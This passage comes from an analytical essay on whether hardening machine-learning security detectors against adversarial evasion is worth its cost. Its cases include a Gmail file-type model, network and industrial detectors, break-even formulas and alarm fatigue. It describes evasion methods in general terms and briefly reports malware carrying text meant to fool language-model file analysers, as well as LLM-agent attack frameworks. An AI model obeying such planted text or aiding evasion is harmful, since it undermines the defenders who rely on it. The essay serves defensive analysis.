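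Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, realised that an attacker could get past Gmail's specialised scanners by fooling Magika instead. If Magika misidentified the file type of a malicious PDF, Gmail would send it to the wrong scanner, which might not recognise the threat. Gmail used the same model that Google had published, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used the gradient to find the bytes that most influenced Magika's answer, tried new values for them, kept the best change and repeated. When the file did not have to keep working, changing 5 bytes fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time.

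A more restricted attack changed only bytes that can be altered without damaging the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes misrouted 90 per cent of samples, and with more changes every attack succeeded.

With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers also tried the complete attack. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and altered it to fool both Magika and simpler file-type checks. When they emailed it to another of their own accounts, Gmail delivered it.

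This test had favourable conditions. The researchers had to remove the file's ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file opened normally on a version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The test was also a single demonstration, so it does not show how often the complete attack would succeed.

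### What Gmail's defence keeps secret

Google could have stopped the white-box attack by training a new model and keeping it private. Nasr and colleagues found in tests that this helped only against attackers with few resources. An attacker who developed disguises on one substitute model succeeded 35 per cent of the time by changing 10 bytes. An attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded much more often.

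The researchers also tried other ways to make the private model differ from the public one. They gave it a different architecture, changed which parts of the file it read, and trained the public model so that its gradients would not match the private model's. None of these changes reduced clean accuracy much, but an attacker could again overcome most of their effect by using more substitute models. When the private model read different parts of the file, an attacker with thousands of substitutes could still succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

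The defence that worked scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Software divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more, to each block. The model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can still change a byte in the file but cannot predict what the model will receive, so a change that fools a model using one key seldom fools a model using another. More rounds would better hide how the scrambled bytes relate to the original ones, but they made the model much less accurate. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

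The researchers tested this defence against an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 substitute models with different keys. By changing 50 bytes, the attacker succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Google deployed the defence in Gmail, where Nasr and colleagues report that their earlier attacks no longer work.

The improvement from 13 bytes and 90 per cent to 50 bytes and 20 per cent is real, but the first attacker had the actual model and the second had only substitutes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from no longer publishing the model that Gmail uses.

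The defence keeps the key and the weights of the private model secret. The attacker may know everything else, including the architecture, the training method and the use of AES. Cryptographers follow the same principle because a short key is easier to protect than a whole design. But a leak would be more troublesome here than in ordinary encryption, because Google would have to retrain the model to work with a new key.

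The defence also depends on attackers being unable to test large numbers of files against Gmail itself, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a large enough budget for such tests could still get through. The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Most common file formats have room for more than 1,000 bytes of harmless changes near the beginning, and the hardened model sometimes made mistakes when the researchers changed many bytes at random.

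### Why testers must know the defence

A defence may stop every existing attack and still fail against one designed for it. Attackers can study a widely used defence for years, so in a fair test the tester knows everything about it except what would stay secret in practice. Nasr and colleagues ran such a test on a defence that changed which parts of a file the model read. A simulated attacker that knew the general scheme sent test files to narrow down which parts those were, and then needed less computing power to succeed.

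*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) shows how results can mislead without such a test. The paper argues that a simple enough network detector needs no separate defence. It compares about 2,200 neural network configurations under three gradient-based attacks. The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. Strong attacks fooled it less than 30 per cent of the time, but they fooled adversarially trained networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features more than half the time. The simple model also had an F1 of 99.5 on unaltered traffic and trained in about 8 seconds.

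Some of this advantage is probably real. A model with fewer features gives an attacker fewer things to change, and the 93 extra features hardly improved accuracy on unaltered traffic. But elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLU to gradient masking. Where ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The weakness may remain, and an attacker could find it with queries or a substitute model, neither of which the researchers tried. They also did not report results for an adversarially trained version of the simple model, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is unnecessary.

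Ennaji and colleagues, who had earlier attacked a network detector by monitoring its workload, proposed a defence against that attack and two others. When signs of probing appear, their software adds random noise to the traffic features before the detector reads them, so the attacker learns less from each attempt. The table shows the results.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attacks caught without defence | Attacks caught with defence |
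|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload monitoring | 85% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer attack | 25% | 62% | 95% | 42% |
| Search along the detector's boundary | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

Accuracy improved in all three tests, but the detector caught fewer attacks in each. The first row shows why accuracy is misleading here. About 89.06 per cent of the records in the full dataset were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had the same accuracy as the defended detector, 89.06 per cent. The noise seems to have made the detector call almost everything harmless.

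Ennaji and colleagues also report 99.3 per cent accuracy when the defence ran only on suspicious traffic. This is weak evidence of protection, because the defence affected just 100 of 1.3 million records and the detector was equally accurate without any attack or defence. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the noise. Such an attacker might repeat each probe several times and average the results, since the noise averages out to zero.

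### Why robustness may not carry over

Hardening a detector against one kind of change can leave it open to another. Without its −*c* term, the toy detector ignores help text. But if the attacker replaces one tampering action and one attempt to hide with equivalents that the detector does not count, the malware's score falls from 8 to 3 and the detector misses it.

Gimenez and colleagues designed a model to resist substitutions like these. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their total stays the same. The model learns such combinations from examples of attacks and passes them to a monotonic network. It resisted 96 per cent of attacks on the EMBER features, with an AUC of 93.0 per cent. However, it can only learn substitutions that appear in its examples.

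Smoothing has a similar limitation, in that models trained on one kind of noise can fail to cope with another. Li trained models on noise in the features that an attacker controls and then tested them with noise in every feature. On one dataset, the share of records for which the detector declined to answer rose from 8 to 68 per cent.

Protection can also carry over in only one direction. Nwokoye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models hardened against attackers who spend more when the expected gain is larger also resisted attackers with a fixed budget, but the reverse was not true. A bank that trained its fraud detector against attackers who spend at most $10 might therefore be unprepared for someone willing to spend $1,000 to steal $50,000. Similarly, adversarial training did not protect one of the water-plant detectors in FEVA-ICS from CorrShift.

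## When is hardening worth its cost?

Hardening a detector is worth its cost if attackers are likely to try evasion, a successful evasion would do serious harm, hardening would make evasion much less likely to succeed, and no cheaper measure would prevent the same harm. All four conditions must hold. For example, a hardened detector is of little use at a plant where an intruder can switch it off.

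### Do real attackers evade learned detectors?

Real attackers evade learned detectors, but the known cases mostly involve simple tricks, not the mathematical methods that researchers study. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that this is why security practitioners had not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

According to slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then studied pages that a cybersecurity company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. There were 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the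 researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

This evidence has a large gap. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labeled it harmless, and the page would not have been among the 9,000. Incident databases have the same problem, because a victim who never notices an attack cannot report it. In their slides, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

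Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, point out that an attacker could also work without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the ones that work best. This takes more trials than using the gradient, which shows which bytes matter most. elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes such as random padding the most practical attack on network detectors, and conclude that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit for these detectors. A defence that stops only gradient-based attacks may therefore protect against a method attackers seldom use.

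*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight cases that others had described as real-world or practical attacks on machine learning. Several were academic experiments, and others were weaknesses that a researcher had reported to the company concerned. Criminals fooled a model for money in only one case. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

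Newer cases show that attackers are trying to evade AI detectors. The malware samples Skynet and Gaslight both contained text meant to fool language models that analyse files, though neither is known to have succeeded in a real investigation.

Attacks on industrial sites have often not required evasion. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on cyberattacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office computers.

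Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers try evasion. A survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a training and research organisation, gives some idea of how often they attack industrial systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 34 per cent of respondents had a cyber incident in their industrial systems in the past year, 1.7 times the 2025 rate. Defenders noticed 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. Evasion could be one reason for the slower detection, but so could a shortage of staff or monitoring equipment.

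### Have AI tools made evasion cheaper?

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their own expertise. AI tools could make evasion easier by supplying some of that expertise.

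CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) warns about tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI, which use agents built on language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

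The guide says that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. Even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed, an attacker who can try more organisations is more likely to find one where a disguise works.

*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) also provides some direct evidence of evasion, from attacks that Italy's national cybersecurity agency observed. One agent coordinated five others that gathered information, mapped targets, found weaknesses, broke in and kept their access. In some cases the agents wrote new malicious code on the spot to get past security tools. The agency said such frameworks also give less experienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. Otto does not say whether the security tools were learned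 detectors or how often the new code worked. But the account is consistent with Outflank's experiment, in which a small language model was trained for about $1,500 to write programs that sometimes got past a commercial detector.

The frameworks are free but not yet easy to use. An executive at the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for nothing to learn. The executive expected a larger change if criminals started renting out ready-made attack services, as they did with ransomware.

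Industrial systems used to have some protection because few attackers understood them. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI is removing this barrier, though they also expect it to help defenders. Many of these experts work for companies that sell security services.

AI has probably made evasion easier, but it has also made other methods of attack easier. An agent that can write disguised malware can also find a controller with a default password. CISA tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools, which suggests that some intruders turn detectors off. Attackers will turn to evasion more often only if it becomes easier than these alternatives.

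### How much harm does a missed attack do?

A missed attack can be very costly at a power or water company. In the SANS survey, 72 per cent of industrial incidents caused some downtime. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that state-backed attackers are already mapping the control loops of physical processes, which they would need to understand to cause deliberate damage. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security products and so has a commercial interest in the warning.

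But a miss costs less on average than the worst outcome, because other protections can stop an attack that the detector misses. Suppose that an attack would do $10 million of damage if it reached a plant's pumps, and that other protections stop 99 of every 100 missed attacks. The average cost of a miss is then $100,000. If an ordinary false alarm costs $100 of an engineer's time, an average miss costs 1,000 times as much, compared with 100,000 times for the worst outcome.

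A missed attack can still be far more expensive than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues show with an example from banking. If a bank's model approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may repay voluntarily or the bank may recover the money in court. But a criminal who tricked the model may already have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it.

### The break-even model

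Raff and colleagues use a simple model to compare the harm that hardening prevents with the errors it adds. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary detector and *z* the accuracy it would lose if hardened. A share *p* of inputs are attacks. A missed attack costs *c*ₐ and an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ.

The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary detector. It also assumes that disguises never work on the hardened detector, which misjudges attacks only as often as it misjudges everything else. Hardening breaks even when both detectors have the same expected cost per input:

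*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

The left side is the cost of the ordinary detector and the right side is the cost of the hardened one. Removing what the two sides have in common leaves:

*p* *c*ₐ(*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*) *c*ₙ *z*

Now the left side is what hardening saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra errors on ordinary inputs. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

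*z* = *p* *A* *c*ₐ / (*p* *c*ₐ + (1 − *p*) *c*ₙ)

The simplified equation in the paper omits a *z*, but the paper's worked example, in the first row of this table, is correct. The ordinary detector is 95 per cent accurate in all three rows.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a missed attack | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 percentage points | 94.05% |
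| 1 in 100 | 100 times an ordinary error | About 48 points | About 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times an ordinary error | About 0.94 points | About 94.06% |

Even very harmful attacks do not justify much hardening if they are rare enough. If one input in a million is an attack, and missing it does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening justifies about the same loss of accuracy as it would if one input in 100 were an attack and a miss did no more harm than an ordinary error.

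The middle row's result is hard to take literally, because no security team could use a detector that is wrong more than half the time. The model treats each error as a separate cost, but thousands of false alarms a day also make people slower to respond to real ones. The model also uses a single cost for false alarms and ordinary misses, although hardening may increase one much more than the other.

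Hardening also costs money before the detector makes any decisions. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that training a robust one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If *D* is this extra cost divided by the number of inputs, and a missed attack costs the same as an ordinary error, hardening pays only if each error costs more than:

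*D* / (*pA* − *z*)

Suppose hardening costs $45,000, the detector will judge 10 million inputs, and 1 per cent of them are attacks. *D* is then $0.0045. If hardening lowers accuracy from 95 to 94.5 per cent, *pA* − *z* is 0.0095 − 0.005, or 0.0045, so hardening pays if an error costs more than $1. If hardening lowers accuracy by 0.95 points or more, it cannot pay, however much an error costs, because it adds at least as many errors as it prevents.

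### What if hardening only works some of the time?

Few experiments support the assumption that every attack succeeds without hardening and disguises never work with it. Measured success rates can replace it. If *s*₀ is the share of attacks that succeed against the ordinary detector and *s*₁ the share that succeed against the hardened one, the largest worthwhile loss becomes:

*z* = *p* *c*ₐ(*s*₀ − *s*₁) / ((1 − *p*) *c*ₙ)

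Suppose a detector faces one attack per million inputs, and each missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. In Alatawi's tests on network detectors, adversarial training lowered the average success rate of altered records by 31 percentage points, from 56 to 25 per cent. The same reduction here would prevent an average of 0.31 misses per million inputs, equal in harm to 3,100 ordinary errors. Hardening would therefore be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than 3,100 extra ordinary errors per million inputs, a loss of 0.31 percentage points in accuracy.

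The table repeats this calculation for other results.

| Case | Attacks that succeed without hardening | Attacks that succeed with hardening | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues' assumption | 100% | About 6% | 0.94 points |
| Gmail's file-type model, with a secret key | 90% | 20% | 0.70 points |
| Water-network decision tree, adversarially trained | 100% | 63% | 0.37 points |
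| Attacker with partial knowledge, perfect hardening | 33% | 0% | 0.33 points |
| Network detectors, adversarially trained | 56% | 25% | 0.31 points |
| Water-plant naive Bayes model, adversarially trained | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Gmail figure is too generous, because only the first attacker had the real model. In earlier research that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attackers. Even perfect hardening is worth less against weak attackers, because most of their attempts would have failed anyway.

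Adversarial training lowered the water-network decision tree's accuracy on ordinary data by about one percentage point, from 68 to 67 per cent. If one input in a million were an attack, only a loss of up to 0.37 points would be acceptable, so hardening would not be worthwhile. But if 1 in 100 inputs were an attack and a missed attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, a loss of up to 37 points would be acceptable, and hardening would clearly be worthwhile. The decision depends far more on how common and harmful attacks are than on the choice of hardening method.

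### Why the attack rate is hard to pin down

Raff and colleagues suggest estimating *p* by carefully checking a random sample of the detector's decisions. This works when attacks are common. If analysts check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, but they can't tell whether the rate is close to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the largest loss worth accepting under the original formula is about 86 points at the higher rate and 0.94 points at the lower one. To rule out rates above 1 in a million with the same confidence, the analysts would have to check about 3 million inputs and find no attacks.

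Hardening also changes the attack rate. Some attackers will give up or switch to another method when a detector becomes harder to fool, so *p* falls. Others will try more often. If hardening cuts an attacker's chance of success from 90 to 20 per cent per attempt, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts still has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Hardening forces an attacker to make more attempts, and each failure raises an alarm. An attacker who needs five attempts on average will usually set off several alarms before getting through. Hardening is much more valuable if the security team investigates the first alarm and locks the attacker out. It is less valuable if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the detector, where failures raise no alarm at the target.

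A low attack rate in the past may also just mean that attackers had easier options. If a utility replaces its default passwords and separates its networks, evasion could become the easiest route left. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen eventually as ordinary security improves, and advise companies to include hardening in their long-term plans even if they don't need it yet.

### The argument for redesigning the system

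For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model instead of hardening the model. They think white-box evasion is usually impractical, because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do the same harm. They think evasion by attackers who know less about the model is realistic, but that other measures can often reduce the risk at lower cost.

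One such measure is to limit who can submit inputs, for example by requiring users to register. Another is to add rules that do not depend on machine learning. The tax office could have required companies to register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key, so a deepfake alone would not have been enough. Regular retraining can also make an attack outdated before anyone uses it.

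Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, show how layered defence works on a large scale. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, such as query attacks. Later layers combine machine learning with other methods, and only a few events reach the deep learning models at the end. Because the result is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer cannot easily tell which layer blocked a message. The spammer also has to get past every layer, so fooling one model is not enough.

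Redesign is not always possible. An antivirus company has to install its detector on customers' computers, where an attacker can take it apart. Raff and colleagues therefore consider hardening one of the few workable responses to the Cylance bypass.

They also make exceptions for three kinds of organisation: those that offer attackers a large reward, those that supply models to other companies, and governments and their suppliers. They recommend that these organisations identify their most exposed models, harden those, and reduce the remaining risk by other means.

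Much critical infrastructure fits these exceptions. A city may own its water utility, and a hostile state may see a power grid as a valuable target. If one company supplies the same detector to hundreds of plants, an attacker could exploit the same weakness at all of them. Operators can therefore argue that the general advice against hardening does not apply to them.

The reply is sound but not decisive, because if a missed detection would be extremely harmful, any measure that prevents the damage becomes more valuable, not only hardening. The paper also does not treat all infrastructure as an exception. It notes that hospitals did not yet seem to suffer adversarial attacks on their models, because ransomware offered attackers more for less effort.

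### Independent sensors, interlocks and manual operation

Industrial plants have protections that an office network lacks. An independent sensor measures the same quantity as another sensor but sends its reading by a separate route. A physical interlock, such as a float switch that cuts power to a pump when a tank is full, prevents a dangerous action whatever the control software commands. In manual operation, staff run the process by hand, without the central control system.

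| Defence | What an attacker must do to defeat it | What it does not cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Falsify readings on a second channel that agree with the first | Quantities that only one sensor measures | Equipment, wiring and calibration |
| Physical interlocks | Reach and disable the device itself | Harm within the permitted limits, and theft of data | Installation, testing and occasional needless shutdowns |
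| Manual operation | Stay hidden, or keep the control system out of use for longer than staff can cope | Damage done before staff take over | Trained staff and regular practice |

Independent sensors make evasion harder because a detector can compare their readings. In the replay experiments by Erba, Taormina and colleagues, for example, replacing only some of a water network's readings usually made the sabotage easier to detect. The benefit disappears if the sensors report through the same controller, since an intruder in that controller can alter all their readings.

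An interlock can prevent damage even if the detector misses the attack. Suppose that 56 per cent of attacks on a plant get past an ordinary detector and 25 per cent get past a hardened one, and that an interlock independently fails once in every 100 attacks. Hardening the detector without adding an interlock lets 25 per cent of attacks cause damage. Adding the interlock to the ordinary detector reduces the share to 0.56 per cent, and hardening the detector as well reduces it to 0.25 per cent.

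Once the plant has the interlock, hardening prevents damage in only 0.31 per cent of attacks instead of 31 per cent. The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting also falls by a factor of 100, from 0.31 points to 0.0031 points at one attack per million inputs. A good interlock can therefore remove most of the reason for hardening a detector that guards against the same damage.

But an interlock protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw. A float switch can stop a tank from overflowing, but it can't stop an attacker who slowly wears out a pump while keeping the water level normal. An interlock also does not help a hospital whose patient records are being copied. If the attacker can reprogram the interlock over the plant's network, its failures are no longer independent of the attack.

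Manual operation limits damage only after staff know something is wrong, so it cannot fully replace a detector. It may also be less available than managers think. Every security leader who answered the question in the SANS survey expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over its IT systems. According to Zorz, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems, and 62 per cent expected to manage temporarily with manual controls.

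The practitioners were much less confident. Only 15 per cent said they could keep critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they could partly do so, and 40 per cent did not know. The leaders' sample was smaller, and both groups were judging their own organisations. Still, many plants have evidently never tried running by hand for that long. Only 58 per cent of the leaders' practice exercises require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to take part, although they would be running the plant. Losing one or two experienced employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk, according to 68 per cent of respondents.

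### Are system defences really cheaper?

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that American policy on AI security should prioritise resilience, the ability to keep essential services running during an attack. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security community. Its 18 recommendations cover basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for industrial systems, and resilience when those defences fail.

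The coalition represents an industry that could profit from more spending on industrial security, which is a reason for caution about its call for AI-enabled defences. Its emphasis on basic security is easier to trust because CISA's guide gives similar advice, urging organisations to limit how many systems they connect to the internet, install security updates promptly, require stronger logins and divide their networks so that a break-in cannot spread easily. Each of these measures works against many kinds of attack, while a hardened detector helps mainly against evasion.

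The coalition's recommendations can be difficult to apply at an old plant. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, calls them great advice that organisations needed 15 or 20 years ago. Some plants depend on equipment that they cannot easily replace, or even isolate from the rest of the network, without disrupting essential services. The coalition's report asks for protection for old systems that cannot receive updates, but Strand objects that such guidance seldom gives operators a realistic way to carry it out.

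Hardening could be more attractive at old plants, where dividing the network might require a shutdown. A detector that only receives copies of network traffic or sensor readings can usually be replaced without stopping the process, and retraining it might take an engineer a few weeks. Such a plant could reasonably harden its detector first, even if dividing the network would protect the plant better.

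Many operators would benefit more from installing a detector than from hardening one. Dedicated industrial detection platforms caught 38 per cent of the incidents in the SANS survey, more than any other method, but 43 per cent of respondents named budget as the main obstacle to expanding them. A company that monitors only half its sites would probably catch more attacks by extending an ordinary detector to the other half than by hardening the existing one.

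### Which detectors meet all four premises?

The case for hardening is strongest for widely sold malware detectors. Attackers can buy a copy and test it in private, and a single bypass may work against every customer. Hardening can block some common tricks, such as adding harmless material, and there are few ways to redesign a product that runs on the attacker's own computer. The manufacturer can also spread the cost over millions of machines. The case is similar for Gmail's file-type model, because anyone could study the published version and the repair added less than a microsecond per file.

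By contrast, hardening a detector is hard to justify at a small water utility with exposed controllers. An attack could do serious harm, but the attacker can get in without fooling a detector, and changing the passwords costs almost nothing. An interlock on the most dangerous equipment would also protect against operator mistakes and broken sensors, which hardening the detector would not.

Whether hardening is worth its cost is harder to judge for a large grid's control centre. A hostile state might have the skill and patience to falsify measurements, and the damage could be enormous, but there is little evidence that hardening would stop such an attacker. In the simulation by Islam, Kurban and colleagues, even the best detector missed the researchers' attack 74 per cent of the time. Securing some of the meters against tampering may be a better investment until stronger detectors exist.

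Hospitals face frequent ransomware attacks, and no interlock can stop someone from encrypting patient records. This strengthens the case for hardened malware detectors, although offline backups would reduce the harm from a missed attack. A hospital usually buys its malware detector, so the manufacturer would do most of the hardening. The hospital would decide whether to pay more for a product that has done well in tests against attackers who know how it works.

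## What does hardening do to the people who answer the alarms?

Hardening can raise the false alarm rate when it stops a detector from relying on evidence that an attacker could fake, which gives staff more alarms to check. Because attacks are rare, even a small rise can add hundreds of false alarms a day. Staff may then respond more slowly, miss real attacks or silence the detector, all of which help an attacker.

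### The base-rate problem

Suppose a network monitor judges a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other events. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9 of its 1,009 alarms (0.9 per cent) are genuine. In general:

share of alarms that are genuine = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, or the share of events that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, false alarms far outnumber genuine ones.

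If hardening doubles the false alarm rate, staff face 2,000 false alarms a day to catch the same nine attacks. Hardening looks better if attackers disguise their attacks, because the table assumes that the ordinary detector then catches four of the ten and the hardened one catches eight.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no disguise | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
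| Hardened, no disguise | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Ordinary, disguised attacks | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Hardened, disguised attacks | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Against disguised attacks, the hardened detector catches twice as many, but the benefit depends on staff checking twice as many alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) first applied this argument to intrusion detectors. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be genuine, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. At 100 false alarms a day, about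 2 per cent of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, still lists this problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that, at typical false alarm rates, a detector that judged every packet separately would produce enough alarms to occupy more than 37,000 analysts per shift.

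### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites earlier research on one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the detection rules, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better accuracy alone would not remove these alerts, because the detector also needs information about which activity the organisation permits.

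There is less evidence on how false alarms affect analysts' decisions. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, note that earlier research on excessive alerts was mostly qualitative. An exception is *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), which analysed the decisions of 51 volunteers at an American university. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other.

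| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The extra false alarms did not significantly change how many attacks the volunteers caught, but they slowed the volunteers down and led them to pass more false alarms to senior analysts. One volunteer in the second group reported passing on doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat.

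Each session lasted less than an hour, so the experiment could not measure fatigue that builds up over months. An earlier study of phishing emails did find that people missed more threats, but only when 99 per cent of the messages were harmless. In the worked example above, more than 99 per cent of alarms are false even before hardening.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes how CISA's red team broke into a government organisation and a water utility, both of which had requested the test. The government organisation's SOC received low- and medium-severity alerts about the intruders but did not respond. Thousands of false alarms, some of higher severity, obscured the real ones.

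The water utility isolated the first three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes this to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a larger budget. The utility still had serious weaknesses, and the red team got much further once the utility's own contacts gave it access to another machine. The test covered only two organisations, so it cannot separate the effect of false alarms from that of other differences, such as poor communication between the government organisation's departments.

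### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff have dealt with frequent alarms for decades. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. The two larger departments averaged one every 30 seconds. About 340,000 of the total were technical alarms, which sound when a monitor loses a sensor's signal.

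Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. Responses were slightly slower in busier hours. The most severe alarms took one second longer to confirm for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and less severe ones took one second longer for every 4.8. If that pattern held, doubling the alarms in a larger department from 120 to 240 an hour would add about 1 second to the response time for the most severe alarms and 25 seconds for the others.

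Staff therefore seem to maintain their response to the most severe alarms by giving the others less attention. That would help an attacker who can keep an alarm's severity low. In 20 interviews, staff described ignoring alarms when several sounded at once or when one patient's monitor sounded repeatedly. However, Johansson and colleagues could not measure how many alarms were false or whether slow responses harmed patients.

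Intensive care is even noisier. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85 to 99 per cent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

Nurses with more alarm fatigue tend to report more burnout. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55, but it drew on few studies and cannot show which causes the other. Time at work may not be the main factor in alarm fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer.

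These studies mostly concern ordinary bedside monitors, so they show how staff respond to many alarms, not what happens when a hospital hardens a learned detector.

### How staff silence a noisy detector
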